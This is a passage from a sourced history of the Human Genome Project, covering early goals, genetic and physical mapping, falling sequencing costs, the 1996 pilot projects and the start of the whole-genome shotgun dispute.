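The committee set a goal of sequencing 1 billion nucleotides a year by 2000, the closest it came to a numerical threshold. To do that on $200 million a year, laboratories would have to get the price below 20 cents per nucleotide, even if they spent nothing on mapping. After two fivefold gains, the same output would cost $40 million to $80 million and need 400 to 800 workers, well within the 1,500 people the committee imagined for the later years. The committee did not make reaching this goal a condition for starting.

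The committee wanted a board of scientists to advise on when to set up large sequencing efforts, rather than setting a threshold in advance. That was sensible in 1988, when nobody knew which methods would work or how cheap they could become. A price chosen too early might have committed the project to a mediocre method, or held it back after a good one had arrived. But people who later disagreed about whether the technology was ready would have no agreed test to settle the matter. In a plan for the project's first five years, the U.S. Department of Energy (1990) reported that almost every relevant technology had improved since 1988, and that planners could now set more specific goals.

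### Objections to sequencing everything

The committee found that biologists generally agreed a physical map was worth having, but it found much less support for large-scale sequencing. Many critics pointed out that 5 percent or less of the genome codes for protein. Cook-Deegan's *Early Skirmishes* quotes Robert Weinberg of the Whitehead Institute, who worried about "wading through a sea of drivel" to reach a few islands of information. Joseph Gall of the Carnegie Institute suggested a large project to sequence only the coding parts. Biologists can isolate these by collecting the messenger RNA that cells make from active genes and copying it back into DNA.

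The committee agreed that most human sequencing in the near future should follow this approach. But it expected sequencing to become so cheap that isolating the coding DNA would take more effort than sequencing everything. Its figures make this plausible. Coding DNA accounts for at most 150 million of the 3 billion nucleotides, so leaving out the rest would save at least $2.85 billion at 1987 prices. If the cost of sequencing fell fivefold twice, the saving would shrink to between $114 million and $228 million. Isolating the coding DNA could cost much of that, because common messenger RNAs turn up repeatedly and rare ones are easy to miss.

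This answer relies on a forecast about prices. The committee also had a better answer that holds at any price. The genome contains instructions for switching genes on and off, and many of these lie outside the messages, so a project that sequenced only the messages would miss them. The committee acknowledged that much of the remaining DNA might have no function.

Other critics doubted that biologists could use so much information, even from the coding parts alone. The committee conceded that the function of most genes would remain unknown for decades after sequencing. It argued that a full catalogue would still be useful, because related genes have similar sequences. A biologist studying how cells respond to calcium could pick out families of proteins that are probably involved, then test them one at a time. Somebody who discovered a new protein in yeast could immediately look up its likely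 human counterparts.

This is a good reply to the claim that the data would be unusable, and it explains why the committee insisted on sequencing other species. It is less convincing on whether the catalogue was worth $3 billion, because the committee did not compare the benefits with what biologists might have learned by spending the same money on studying the functions of genes they already knew.

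The remaining complaint was that the project would take money from other research and leave biologists knowing less overall. The committee replied that the money had to be new, and that including other organisms would keep the work useful to the rest of biology. It added that cheap sequencing would free individual laboratories from a tedious job that each was doing inefficiently. The point about efficiency is sound, but the committee could only recommend new money, since it had no power over budgets. Even new money might otherwise have gone to different biological research.

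*Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the worry about funding among several objections it calls "seriously misguided" in retrospect. But the genome project's success does not show what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. A WBUR commentary (2012) raised the same complaint about ENCODE, a later project to catalogue the working parts of the genome. ENCODE had cost $200 million, enough for about 125 ordinary research grants, and the commentary acknowledged that nobody could measure what those grants would have produced.

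## Building the maps, 1990 to 2001

In April 1990, NIH and DOE set deadlines based on the committee's advice on mapping. Their joint plan for fiscal years 1991 to 1995, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990), kept the committee's long-term aims, added a price target for sequencing, and gave the mapping laboratories shorter-term goals.

| | Committee's goal, 1988 | Agencies' goal for 1995 |
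|---|---|---|
| Genetic linkage map | Markers 1 centimorgan apart on average (about 3,000 markers) | Markers 2 to 5 centimorgans apart (600 to 1,500 markers) |
| Physical map | A complete set of ordered clones within 10 years | A landmark about every 100,000 nucleotides on every chromosome (about 30,000 landmarks), and unbroken stretches of 2 million nucleotides across large parts of the genome |

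The looser genetic goal was only a step toward 1 centimorgan, but the physical goal changed more. The committee had wanted clones, while the agencies mainly wanted landmarks, because nobody could yet join enough clones together. In 1990 a typical run of overlapping clones had two to six members, each holding at most 40,000 nucleotides, so it covered less than a quarter of a million nucleotides. The agencies thought runs of 2 million nucleotides were a challenging but reasonable goal. They did not estimate how much of the genome laboratories could cover with runs that long by 1995.

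### Landmarks that any laboratory could test

A laboratory that ordered its clones by fingerprint could not easily compare its map with one made by a different method, because the two maps had no landmarks in common. In 1989 Olson and other former members of the committee proposed a landmark that everyone could use, the *sequence-tagged site* (STS), which is a short stretch of DNA that occurs only once in the genome.

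Biologists test for an STS with the polymerase chain reaction, which copies one chosen stretch of DNA. They order two short synthetic pieces of DNA that match the ends of the stretch and add them, along with a copying enzyme, to a sample. Each round of copying doubles the amount, so 30 rounds turn one copy into about a billion. If the sample does not contain the stretch, the reaction copies almost nothing. The test therefore shows whether a given clone, cell or chromosome contains the STS, regardless of who prepared it.

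These tests can also put clones in order. If clone 1 contains landmarks *a* and *b*, clone 2 contains *b* and *c*, and clone 3 contains *c* and *d*, then the landmarks probably lie in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*.

NIH and DOE saw a practical advantage in this. The 1988 committee had budgeted for a central store of clones, but a laboratory that knows an STS's sequence can find that spot in its own DNA without requesting a clone. Other laboratories could also check a map by testing some of its landmarks. The agencies still had doubts in 1990, since hardly any mapping project had tried the system and nobody knew what the landmarks would cost to produce. In *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, an account from inside NIH, Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recall considerable scepticism at first and then quick adoption.

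### The genetic map

Genetic linkage mapping was already mature in 1988, but within a few years geneticists had abandoned the kind of marker it relied on.

The 1987 map used 403 sites where an enzyme cuts some people's DNA but not other people's. Such a site normally has two versions, cut and uncut, and at most half of all people carry both. Only those people are informative as parents, because if a parent's two chromosomes carry the same version, the geneticist cannot tell which copy a child received. The work was slow, and by 1991 people were asking whether the project would ever produce a map with markers 1 centimorgan apart. NIH started a stopgap project to build one with markers 10 to 15 centimorgans apart.

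A new kind of marker, the microsatellite, soon overtook the earlier kind. A microsatellite is a short sequence of nucleotides, such as AC, repeated many times in a row, and the number of repeats differs from person to person. Because a microsatellite can have many versions, more parents carry two different ones, which lets researchers tell which one a child inherited. Any laboratory can test for a microsatellite with the polymerase chain reaction.

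Généthon, a French laboratory, made the fullest use of microsatellites. The French Muscular Dystrophy Association and a Paris research centre, the Center for the Study of Human Polymorphisms (CEPH), founded it in 1991. Its mapping chief, Jean Weissenbach, told The Scientist's *Hot Papers* that its purpose was to supply maps that would speed up the search for disease genes. Généthon published its first genetic map in October 1992. By June 1994, Gyapay, Morissette and colleagues had placed 2,066 microsatellites by studying eight large families (*The 1993-1994 Genethon human genetic linkage map*, 1994). For 60 percent of these markers, more than 70 percent of people are informative. The map covered 3,690 centimorgans in 1,266 intervals averaging 2.9 centimorgans, which met the agencies' 1995 goal a year early.

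Three months later an international consortium combined this map with several others. *A comprehensive human linkage map with centimorgan density* (Murray, Buetow and colleagues, 1994) listed 5,840 markers and genes. *Genetic Map Goal Met Ahead of Schedule* (Human Genome News, 1994) gave the average spacing as 0.7 centimorgans, closer than the committee had asked for in 1988.

The map was somewhat less precise than that figure suggests. The consortium could establish a unique order for only 970 of the 5,840 sites, or about one every 4 centimorgans. It knew roughly where the others were, but not always which of two neighbours came first. This is a limit of the method, because markers 0.7 centimorgans apart separate in about 7 of every 1,000 sperm or egg cells. A study that follows 200 such cells through families will see one or two separations, or none, and cannot order the markers reliably.

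Rough positions were usually enough to find genes. Guyer and colleagues write that a geneticist now had a more than 99 percent chance of placing a gene near a known marker, in a region smaller than 0.2 percent of the genome, or about 6 million nucleotides. NIH cut its spending on genetic maps and encouraged the laboratories to move to physical ones.

### The physical map in yeast

Physical mapping was harder. Many groups hoped to use *yeast artificial chromosomes* (YACs), which are long clones that yeast can carry. Cohen, Chumakov and Weissenbach analysed 33,000 YACs from CEPH for *A first-generation physical map of the human genome* (1993), averaging 900,000 nucleotides each, enough to cover the genome ten times over. They searched the collection for more than 2,000 genetic markers spread over 90 percent of the genome.

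BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported this as a physical map of 90 percent of the genome, but that figure measured how widely the markers were spread. Two years later, after confirmatory tests, *A YAC contig map of the human genome* (1995) reliably covered about 75 percent of the genome, in 225 runs of clones averaging 10 million nucleotides each. That was still a large advance on 1990, when the agencies had hoped for runs of 2 million.

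A group led from the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts relied less on clones. Hudson and colleagues (1995), in *An STS based map of the human genome*, placed 15,086 landmarks an average of 199,000 nucleotides apart. They tested 10,850 landmarks against YACs, took the positions of 5,264 markers from a genetic linkage map, and placed 6,193 landmarks with *radiation hybrids*. These are rodent cells that have absorbed pieces of human chromosomes shattered by X-rays, and each cell line keeps a random selection of the pieces. Two landmarks that lie close together usually end up on the same piece, so a cell line tends to have both or neither. Biologists can therefore estimate the distance between two landmarks by counting how often only one is present. Family studies use the same logic, but X-rays let the experimenter produce many more breaks.

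NHGRI's genetics timeline entry *1995* treats this map as a milestone towards the goal of a landmark every 100,000 nucleotides by 1998. In 1990 the agencies had aimed to reach that density by 1995, so at the original deadline the physical map was about half as dense as planned.

### Two fragments in one clone

Many YACs were chimeric, meaning one clone contained two fragments from unrelated parts of the genome. Two pieces of human DNA could stick together in the test tube before they entered the yeast. A yeast cell could also take up two separate clones and splice them together at a repeated sequence they shared. Estimates of the share of chimeric clones in the largest human collections commonly ran from about 40 to 60 percent.

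Suppose a laboratory is mapping chromosome 4 and uses landmark *c* to pull out a YAC. One end of this YAC comes from chromosome 11, but the laboratory doesn't know that. It sequences that end, makes a new landmark from it and searches for other clones that contain that landmark. The search finds clones from chromosome 11, which overlap one another, so nothing looks wrong and the laboratory keeps extending the map. The map now runs from chromosome 4 into chromosome 11, and anyone who uses it to look for a gene beyond *c* will search the wrong chromosome. If half of all clones are chimeric like this one, a chain of five clones picked at random has about a 3 percent chance of containing no chimeras.

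Biologists had several ways to detect these clones. They could attach a fluorescent dye to a clone's DNA and let it bind to chromosomes on a microscope slide. A sound clone binds in one place, and a chimeric one usually binds in two. They could also test the clone for landmarks that a genetic or radiation hybrid map had already placed on different chromosomes. The ten-fold coverage also helped, because neighbouring landmarks turn up together in several independent clones, whereas a false pair usually appears in only one. Mappers could therefore reject any link that depended on a single YAC. This made the map more reliable but also removed some genuine links, which helps explain why ten genomes' worth of clones gave a reliable map of only three-quarters of the genome.

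YACs also often lost pieces of human DNA as the yeast grew, as Guyer and colleagues note. This fault was harder to see, because a clone that loses a piece between two landmarks still has the landmarks in the right order and passes the test.

Mappers could work around both faults, but in sequencing the faults were much more serious. Sequencing a chimeric clone would join two unrelated stretches of the genome, and sequencing a shortened clone would omit DNA without leaving a visible gap.

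### A new clone map in bacteria

The sequencing laboratories therefore went back to cloning human DNA in bacteria. Bacteria keep only one or two copies of a *bacterial artificial chromosome*, or BAC, in each cell, so there are few copies to recombine and the human DNA in them is more stable. According to DOE's *Highlights of Research Progress*, BACs and similar clones called PACs hold 90,000 to 300,000 nucleotides. They are much shorter than YACs, so more are needed to cover a chromosome, but they are several times longer than the clones of the 1980s and represent the genome more evenly.

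When pilot sequencing of human DNA began in 1995, laboratories used the existing landmarks to pick out BACs and PACs for the regions they wanted. This was too slow, and Guyer and colleagues recall that mapping fell behind sequencing even in the pilot period. Laboratories also claimed regions and kept others out of them, so NIH had to write rules for giving up claims that were holding up the rest of the work.

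In October 1998 a team at Washington University in St Louis set out to fingerprint 300,000 BACs in a year, enough to cover the genome about 15 times. Biologists had ordered yeast and worm clones by fingerprint in the 1980s, but the human genome was 25 times the size of any they had mapped this way. With a redesigned gel that held 192 clones, the team processed more than 20,000 fingerprints a week.

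A computer program then grouped clones whose fingerprints matched. A strict rule for matching breaks the map into many small groups, while a loose one joins clones that do not belong together. The team required an overlap of about 75 percent, which produced 7,133 groups. False joins reappeared in a new form, because the program sometimes merged unrelated sets of good clones. The team found and split about 600 such groups by hand. It then compared the clones at the ends of each group under a looser rule of about 50 percent, and accepted a join only if the fingerprints made sense in the resulting order. The number of groups fell from a peak of about 7,700 to 1,246 by October 2000, and to 965 when the map came out in February 2001.

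The team estimated that the map covered about 96 percent of chromosomes 21 and 22, apart from their densely packed regions, and expected similar coverage elsewhere. It also ran the fluorescence test on 96 BACs. Six gave no signal, and three lit up in more than one place, possibly because they contained repeated sequences. The other 87 each lit up in one place, and 82 of them were on the chromosome the map predicted. The team could not compare the remaining five because the map gave no single position for them.

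A nearly complete set of ordered clones took 13 years instead of 10, and by then much of the genome had a draft sequence. The team used overlapping sequences to join groups of clones, and in turn used the map to find that as many as 11.5 percent of the human sequences in the public database had the wrong clone name attached.

### What survived from the early maps

Mappers replaced most of the clones but kept most of the landmarks. The 2001 team positioned 96,283 BACs along the chromosomes by testing its clones for 13,695 markers, many of them from the Généthon map and a map of human genes. The gene map grew out of *A gene map of the human genome* (1996), which placed more than 16,000 genes using YACs, radiation hybrids and a framework of about 1,000 genetic markers. By 1999 its successor had more than 50,000 landmarks, and the BAC team used this later map as its main guide to order along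 the chromosomes.

The YACs contributed little directly to the sequence. A few early maps made from bacterial clones stayed in use longer. For example, the Department of Energy's laboratory at Livermore published a detailed map of chromosome 19 in 1995, and the team included its data in the new map.

This pattern makes the agencies' 1990 choice of landmarks look wise. An STS is information that anyone can use to test any kind of clone. If laboratories had recorded their results only as an order of particular YACs, they would have had to redo much more of the work when YACs proved unreliable. Biologists also learned from the early work that YACs were unreliable, although that was an expensive way to find out. The committee had expected trouble of this kind but had not predicted which method would fail.

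### Disease genes found before the sequence

The committee had also promised that maps would be useful long before anyone had the full sequence. The search for the Huntington's disease gene shows how hard such work was without maps. Cook-Deegan's *A New Social Contract*, another chapter of *The Gene Wars*, presents the first step as extraordinary luck, because the marker that led researchers to chromosome 4 in 1983 was among the first they tried. But the gene lay in a complex and confusing region, and finding it then took a decade of work. The paper that announced it had 58 authors from six groups.

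A dense genetic map made it routine to find the region containing a gene. Ordered clones and better clone collections then helped researchers find the gene itself. The Department of Energy reports that researchers found BRCA1, the first gene shown to raise the risk of breast cancer, in a BAC after other kinds of clone had failed. PACs later helped them isolate a second such gene, BRCA2. Women in affected families could take a test to learn whether they had inherited the risk.

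The search for a Parkinson's gene shows how a map of genes could help. In 1996 researchers traced an inherited form of the disease to a region of chromosome 4. Other biologists had already placed the gene for a brain protein, alpha-synuclein, in that region, and by mid-1997 the researchers had found a mutation in it. They had a plausible candidate from the map, whereas the Huntington's researchers had to discover their gene from scratch. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the region the Huntington's researchers had to search was unusually difficult.

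NHGRI (1994) counted 36 genes that researchers had isolated since 1986 by first locating them with linkage maps. It published the count to accompany the consortium's map of September 1994, so most of the 36 were found with older, sparser maps. The count shows that the method worked, but not how much the denser maps added.

The genetic linkage map has the best claim to have been worth its cost. The committee expected it to cost about $40 million, a fifth of one year's planned budget, and geneticists could use it for any inherited disease as soon as it appeared, whether or not a sequence followed. But finding a gene rarely led quickly to a treatment, and Cook-Deegan notes that most people eligible for the Huntington's test decided against it after counselling. The map's main benefit in the 1990s was faster research.

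The case for the YAC maps is weaker. Gene hunters used them for several years, but the maps took a great deal of effort, contained many errors and were soon replaced. Their most lasting product was the set of landmarks that mappers used them to place.

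## Cheaper sequencing and the decision to begin, 1990 to 2003

Mapping laboratories began the 1990s with methods that roughly worked, but sequencing was still far too slow and expensive to use on the whole genome. By April 1990 biologists had sequenced about 5 million bases of human DNA, in many short stretches. The largest genome anyone had fully sequenced was that of a virus, with 170,000 bases.

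In their plan of that month, NIH and DOE estimated that laboratories that routinely sequenced DNA were spending $2 to $5 per finished base, meaning one whose accuracy they had adequately confirmed. Two years earlier, the National Research Council committee had put the cost at $1 to $2. Prices had probably not risen. The agencies' estimate looks more realistic because the committee had based its lower figure on a pace of work that no laboratory had sustained.

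### The 50-cent rule

The committee had not said how cheap sequencing should become before bulk sequencing began, but the agencies did. They would not consider sequencing a whole chromosome, or any other project larger than a pilot, until the cost fell to 50 cents per base. Each pilot would cover 200,000 to 1 million bases, and together the pilots would produce 10 million bases of human DNA in long unbroken stretches by 1995. The agencies would then assess the cost again.

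Alberts, the committee's chairman, described almost exactly this condition to Gitschier as his own committee's advice. He was speaking more than 20 years later and probably confused the two documents, although his committee may have discussed the 50-cent figure without publishing it.

The agencies were also vague about the threshold. Their five-year goal was a price of 50 cents per base, but elsewhere in the plan they wrote that large-scale sequencing would be cost-effective only below 50 cents, and that keeping the project within its budget would take a price "well below" that. Each extra cent per base adds $30 million to the cost of the human sequence.

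In 1993 the agencies changed their goal. Francis Collins had just taken over the NIH genome programme, and David Galas had run the Department of Energy's. In *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, they wrote that laboratories might reach 50 cents a base by 1996 but would still be too slow to sequence the whole genome. The new goal was a combined capacity of 50 million bases a year by 1998. Even at that rate, one human genome would take 60 years, so they asked for an immediate $100 million a year for sequencing technology alone. The entire US project received $170.6 million that year, $48 million less than the agencies had projected it would need.

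The goals set in 1993 did not include a price for sequencing. HHS, the government department that contains NIH, could therefore tell Congress in 1998 that the project had met or exceeded all the 1993 goals, although most laboratories had missed the original deadline for sequencing at 50 cents per base.

### What a finished base cost

Collins and Galas warned that the cost of sequencing was hard to measure, because laboratories used different approaches and accurate sequence costs more than rough sequence. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *Faster, Cheaper Methods to Read DNA Focus on Systems Integration, Miniaturization* (1996) put the 1990 price as high as $10 per base, twice the agencies' upper estimate at the time. The final price comes from *Lessons from Large-Scale Biology* (2003) by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the project's managers. The third column of the table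 adjusts each price for US consumer price inflation.

| Date | Price per finished base | In 1987 dollars | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | $1 to $2 | $1 to $2 | The committee's estimate for a skilled worker in a well-equipped laboratory, at 1987 costs |
| April 1990 | $2 to $5 | $1.75 to $4.35 | Laboratories that sequenced routinely (NIH and DOE) |
| June 1996 | 50 cents to $1 | 36 to 72 cents | About $1 at most large laboratories, about 50 cents at a very few (National Human Genome Research Institute) |
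| October 1998 | About 50 cents | 35 cents | Average at large centres, from the agencies' third five-year plan |
| November 2002 | About 9 cents | 6 cents | Centres producing 1.4 billion finished bases a year (Collins, Morgan and Patrinos) |

The committee had hoped for two fivefold gains, which would have cut its own price to between 4 and 8 cents. The project's price of 9 cents was just above that range, but adjusted for inflation it was in the middle. By then the laboratories were also working to a stricter standard of at most one error in 10,000 bases, compared with the committee's one in 1,000.

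The price of sequencing a base fell between 11-fold and about 110-fold, depending on the starting figure. It cannot have fallen by five orders of magnitude, as some claim, because sequencing a base would once have had to cost $9,000.

The price of sequencing fell four- to tenfold between 1990 and 1998, to 50 cents per base. It fell faster over the next four years, dropping more than fivefold after full production had begun.

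### The methods that delivered

The fluorescent machine mattered most of the sequencing methods that people were developing in 1988. Leroy Hood's laboratory announced one in 1986 and Applied Biosystems put one on sale in 1987, according to *Historical Perspective, Development and Applications of Next-Generation Sequencing in Plant Virology*. The chemistry and the gel stayed the same, but copies now carried a different coloured dye depending on whether they ended in A, C, G or T, so all four kinds could share one lane. A laser near the bottom of the gel lit up the copies as they passed, and the machine recorded the order of the colours.

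In 1990, one person with one of these machines in the best laboratories could produce about 2,000 finished bases a day, or half a million over 250 working days. That was the most the committee had hoped for after one fivefold gain. The price did not fall in proportion, because the rate applied only to DNA that was already prepared, and preparation was the main expense.

Most of the later progress came from improving the steps around the sequencing machine. Sequencing centres used robots to purify DNA and set up reactions, computers to track samples, and better enzymes and dyes. Speeding up one step often just moved the delay to another. By 1996, machines could produce data much faster than laboratories could collect and interpret it.

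Software helped with that. A base-calling program converts the machine's record of colours into letters and gives each letter a confidence value. Suppose two overlapping readings disagree about one position, where one has an A with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error and the other has a G with a 1 in 10 chance. The confidence values let a program choose the A, which it could not do from the letters alone. The widely used assembly program PHRAP worked with these values, so it could join readings that were unreliable in places.

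Finishing was harder to automate. An assembled sequence usually has gaps and doubtful spots, which a skilled worker has to find and repair by ordering new readings. JASON (1997), a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, found that finishing took about half the effort at some centres. The only software for it was simple editing programs.

The last big improvement was the capillary machine, which sorts the DNA in separate thin tubes instead of side by side in one slab of gel. Samples in a slab can drift, which can cause the software to misidentify the lanes. Separate tubes prevent this and take less work to load. In 1990 the agencies had listed capillary gels among the "entirely new approaches" worth funding, along with mass spectrometry, X-ray imaging and microscopes that can detect single atoms. Capillary gels were the only one of these that contributed much to the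 human sequence, and the closest to existing practice.

George Church at Harvard developed another candidate, multiplex sequencing. He mixed dozens of tagged fragments, ran them through a gel together, and then used probes to read them one at a time. This required fewer gels and worked on some bacterial genomes, but the big human genome centres chose the fluorescent machines. By 1997 JASON regarded the Applied Biosystems model as the standard.

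The more radical methods were not close to ready. JASON heard nine presentations on them, including some on attempts to hold a single DNA molecule by one end, detach its nucleotides one by one and identify each as it came off. Some biologists had wanted to do this for 30 years, but JASON argued that the invention of gels, and later of a quick way to copy DNA, had removed the immediate need for it. The Department of Energy was spending $13 million a year on technology, including $1.7 million on radical methods. JASON wanted to raise the total to $20 million, mainly to benefit research after the first human genome. Machines based on new principles went on sale from 2005, too late for the project.

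The price therefore fell mainly because laboratories refined and scaled up a method from the 1970s. This took a good deal of invention, but the basic chemistry stayed the same. Scale explains even more of the growth in output. The best laboratories of the mid-1980s produced about 1,000 bases a day, while in January 2000 the project's 20 centres together produced 1,000 a second. That is an 86,000-fold increase, far larger than any estimate of the fall in price, though it overstates the later centres' improvement because it combines the output of 20 centres and counts raw readings that overlapped many times.

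### Calls to start early

By late 1994, some of the people with the most experience of large-scale sequencing thought the project had waited long enough. John Sulston, in Cambridge, England, and Robert Waterston, at Washington University in St Louis, led the sequencing of the nematode worm. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) dates Sulston and Waterston's move into human sequencing to 1994. That December, the two men proposed sequencing nearly all of the human genome by 2001, four years ahead of schedule, by accepting somewhat lower accuracy and leaving the most difficult stretches for later.

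Maynard Olson joined them in October 1995 with an article in *Science* called "A Time to Sequence". He had not always favoured starting, and in 1987 had told the committee that simply scaling up the technology of the day would fail. Maxson Jones and colleagues record that Olson, Waterston and Sulston called for pilot projects that year. Eric Lander of the Whitehead Institute also wanted the work to go much faster, but the centres' leaders disagreed sharply about how to do it.

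Hardly anyone still doubted that the full sequence was worth having. *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997) cites Olson's article to support its statement that these doubts had "evaporated almost entirely". The remaining objections were about whether the methods were ready.

Price was the most obvious reason to wait. At $1 per base, the human sequence alone would use up the committee's whole 15-year budget, and much cheaper methods seemed to be coming. GEN's *Faster, Cheaper Sequencing & Drug Discovery Drive HGP Commercialization* (1995), from a biotechnology trade magazine, reported that some companies claimed their alternative technologies could sequence 7,000 to 9,000 bases an hour, at prices starting from 5 cents a base. If that was true, it would have been foolish to spend $1 a base. But the big centres were still using the standard machines two years later, and the project never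 quite reached 5 cents. Companies have a reason to be optimistic about their own products, and a funder who waited for every method they promised would never start.

Accuracy was a harder question, because a faster and cheaper sequence might have to be redone. Sulston and Waterston's plan gave up some quality so that researchers could use the sequence several years earlier. Whether this was worthwhile depended on how much it would cost to repair the sequence later, and nobody had enough experience with human DNA to know that cost.

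### The pilots of 1996

The NIH programme, soon to be called the National Human Genome Research Institute, answered these questions by paying for a large test. The maps were nearly ready to support it. Collins (1995) wrote in *Evolution of a Vision* that the physical maps were within 18 months of completion.

In April 1996 the National Human Genome Research Institute announced grants worth $60 million over three years to six US centres. Its *Pilot Study Explores Feasibility of Sequencing Human DNA* (1996) gives a target of about 3 percent of the genome, or 90 million bases, in the first two years. The first year's grants came to a little over $18 million. If the institute divided the rest equally between the other two years, meeting the target would cost a little over 40 cents per base, including the development of better methods. The Department of Energy also funded pilots.

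The centres tried different approaches:

- Waterston's group at Washington University received the most, $6.7 million in the first year. With Sulston's laboratory it had already completed 37 million bases of the worm genome, and it would test ways of managing work on that scale.
- Lander's group at the Whitehead Institute, with $4.1 million, would build a robotic system that a team of about 25 people could run.
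- The Institute for Genomic Research, in Maryland, received $3.2 million to improve the path from maps to sequence and to write software for tracking and assembly.
- Stanford University received $2.5 million to try a strategy that involved more mapping at the start and less computing afterwards.
- Baylor College of Medicine, with $1.3 million, worked on dyes and on reducing the number of readings needed for an accurate result.
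- Olson, now at the University of Washington in Seattle, received $1 million to make detailed maps that would reduce the number of readings and provide a separate check on the assembled sequence.

All six would aim for one error in 10,000 bases. Mark Guyer, an official at the institute, said the pilots would help determine whether that accuracy was necessary at full scale and whether laboratories could afford it.

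These projects came too early under the agencies' 1990 rule. They averaged 15 million bases per centre, when the rule allowed 1 million, and most large laboratories were still paying about $1 a base. But no centre was attempting a whole chromosome, and a few laboratories had shown that 50 cents a base was possible.

Relaxing the rule was sensible. The agencies could not infer what a much larger laboratory would pay from the price at one that sequences 1 million bases a year, so they had to fund bigger projects to find out. A pilot also limits the loss if the price stays too high. Two months later, as a hedge, the institute awarded nearly $13 million to other groups to develop systems ten times faster than existing ones.

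By October 1998 laboratories around the world had finished 180 million bases of human DNA, about 6 percent of the genome, and 111 million from other species. The target in the 1993 plan was 80 million from all species combined. Sequencing cost large centres about 50 cents per base on average.

### From pilots to full production

That month the agencies published a plan to complete the human sequence by the end of 2003, two years earlier than they had promised. They called the goal "highly ambitious, even audacious". The world's laboratories could then sequence about 90 million bases a year, a rate at which the remaining 94 percent of the genome would have taken more than 30 years. The agencies set a target of at least 500 million bases a year by 2003, at no more than 25 cents per base.

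It also added an interim goal, a "working draft" of at least 90 percent of the genome by the end of 2001. To sequence a mapped clone, a laboratory breaks copies of it into random pieces, reads them and assembles the readings by computer. The result covers most of the clone, with some gaps and errors, and is good enough for finding many genes. Finishing the sequence is slow and comes later. By separating the two steps, the plan gave biologists a useful draft early, much as Sulston and Waterston had wanted in 1994, and kept the final standard at one error in 10,000 bases.

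NIH and the Department of Energy held eight workshops over a year and presented a draft plan at a public meeting in May 1998, and then their scientific advisory councils approved the final version. No single person or vote decided that the technology was ready. The process came close to what the 1988 committee had wanted, which was for a board of scientists to advise on the decision. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funded Sulston's Sanger Centre, made its own commitment. NIH and the Department of Energy expected to contribute 60 to 70 percent of the sequence.

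By then, the 50-cent rule had little to do with the decision to begin. The average price had just reached 50 cents a base, and the plan mentioned this only as the starting point for a further cut. Its case for going ahead rested on the value of the sequence and on what the centres had learned from the pilots and smaller genomes. But the agencies were still counting on the price to fall. Finishing the remaining 2.8 billion bases would cost $1.4 billion at 50 cents each and $700 million at the 25 cents they hoped to reach.

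In February 1999, Collins met the directors of the sequencing centres in Houston and proposed an even tighter schedule, with the draft finished in spring 2000, about 18 months early. Less than 15 percent of the genome had been sequenced, and a private company, Celera, was competing to sequence it too. Collins, Morgan and Patrinos recall that attempts to raise a centre's output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed, and this plan needed a tenfold increase within months. It also relied on brand-new capillary machines that performed poorly at first. The directors agreed anyway, and the draft was public by 26 June 2000.

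Production also changed which laboratories did the work. The committee had preferred about ten medium-sized centres that would compete for money. NIH did make centres compete, and phased out those that fell behind on output or cost. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright, 2002) reports that the five largest centres were on course to do 85 percent of the sequencing.

The cost fell from 50 cents to 9 during this period. Production probably caused much of this, because large orders justified investment in automation and centres had to keep cutting costs to hold on to their grants. If so, the agencies could not have got the same price by waiting. JASON had worried that a rush to finish would instead lead laboratories to settle on methods too soon. That happened to some extent, since nobody replaced the basic chemistry, but the existing method had more room for improvement than JASON's description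 of it as "barely adequate" suggests.

### The finished sequence and its price

The project announced the finished sequence in April 2003. It covered about 99 percent of the part of the genome that contains nearly all the genes. Biologists could not read the densely packed regions, such as those at the middle of each chromosome, with the methods of the time. They did not read them in full until the 2020s.

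To check quality, two other centres examined randomly chosen files from each centre. This served much the same purpose as the outside inspectors the committee had suggested. *Personalised Medicine* gives the final error rate as about one in 100,000 bases, which is ten times better than the project's own standard and a hundred times better than the committee's 1988 standard.

The total cost depends on what one counts. Lambright puts the US share at about $3 billion, two-thirds from NIH and one-third from the Department of Energy, with several hundred million more from the Wellcome Trust and foreign governments. The other common figure is $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Both include the maps, technology development, the sequencing of other species, ethics research, and management.

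Sequencing human DNA was a much smaller expense. At 9 cents per base, 3 billion bases would cost $270 million, but the project paid more because it produced much of the sequence earlier, at higher prices. The National Human Genome Research Institute estimated that a second human genome would cost up to $50 million with 2003 technology. That is less than 2 cents per base, presumably because laboratories could use the first genome as a guide and skip much of the mapping and finishing.

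## Whether the maps were needed: the whole-genome shotgun dispute

The public project sequenced the human genome from mapped clones, as the National Research Council committee had expected. The committee had dismissed the main alternative in one paragraph. A project to sequence a large genome full of repeats, it wrote, "would not start with short, randomly selected genome fragments", even though that was the easiest way to get a lot of sequence quickly. In 1998 the private company Celera set out to sequence the human genome from such fragments.

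The committee did not object to sequencing random fragments on a smaller scale. It described three methods for sequencing a single clone, including shotgun sequencing, which assembles readings from random pieces. The public project later used this method. A whole-genome shotgun skips the clone map and applies the method to the entire genome at once.

### Random reads and the gaps between them

A read is the stretch of DNA that a machine sequences in one go. An assembly program joins reads whose ends match. For example, it would join a read that ends in GATTACA to one that begins with GATTACA, although real programs require a longer match. Biologists call the resulting unbroken sequence a contig.

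In 1988 Eric Lander and the mathematician Michael Waterman worked out how many gaps to expect. They were writing about ordering clones by fingerprint, but the same reasoning applies to reads. Suppose a laboratory makes $N$ reads, each $L$ bases long, at random positions in a genome of $G$ bases. The coverage, $c = NL/G$, is the number of times it reads an average base. A gap follows a read if no other read starts within its length. On average $c$ reads start in a stretch that long, so the chance that none does is $e^{-c}$, and

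$$\text{expected gaps} \approx N e^{-c}$$

For 3 billion bases, 500-base reads and tenfold coverage, $N$ is 60 million and $e^{-10}$ is about 0.000045. That leaves roughly 2,700 gaps, averaging 50 bases each.

| Coverage | Reads of 500 bases | Expected gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 2.2 million |
| 3 | 18 million | 900,000 |
| 5 | 30 million | 200,000 |
| 10 | 60 million | 2,700 |

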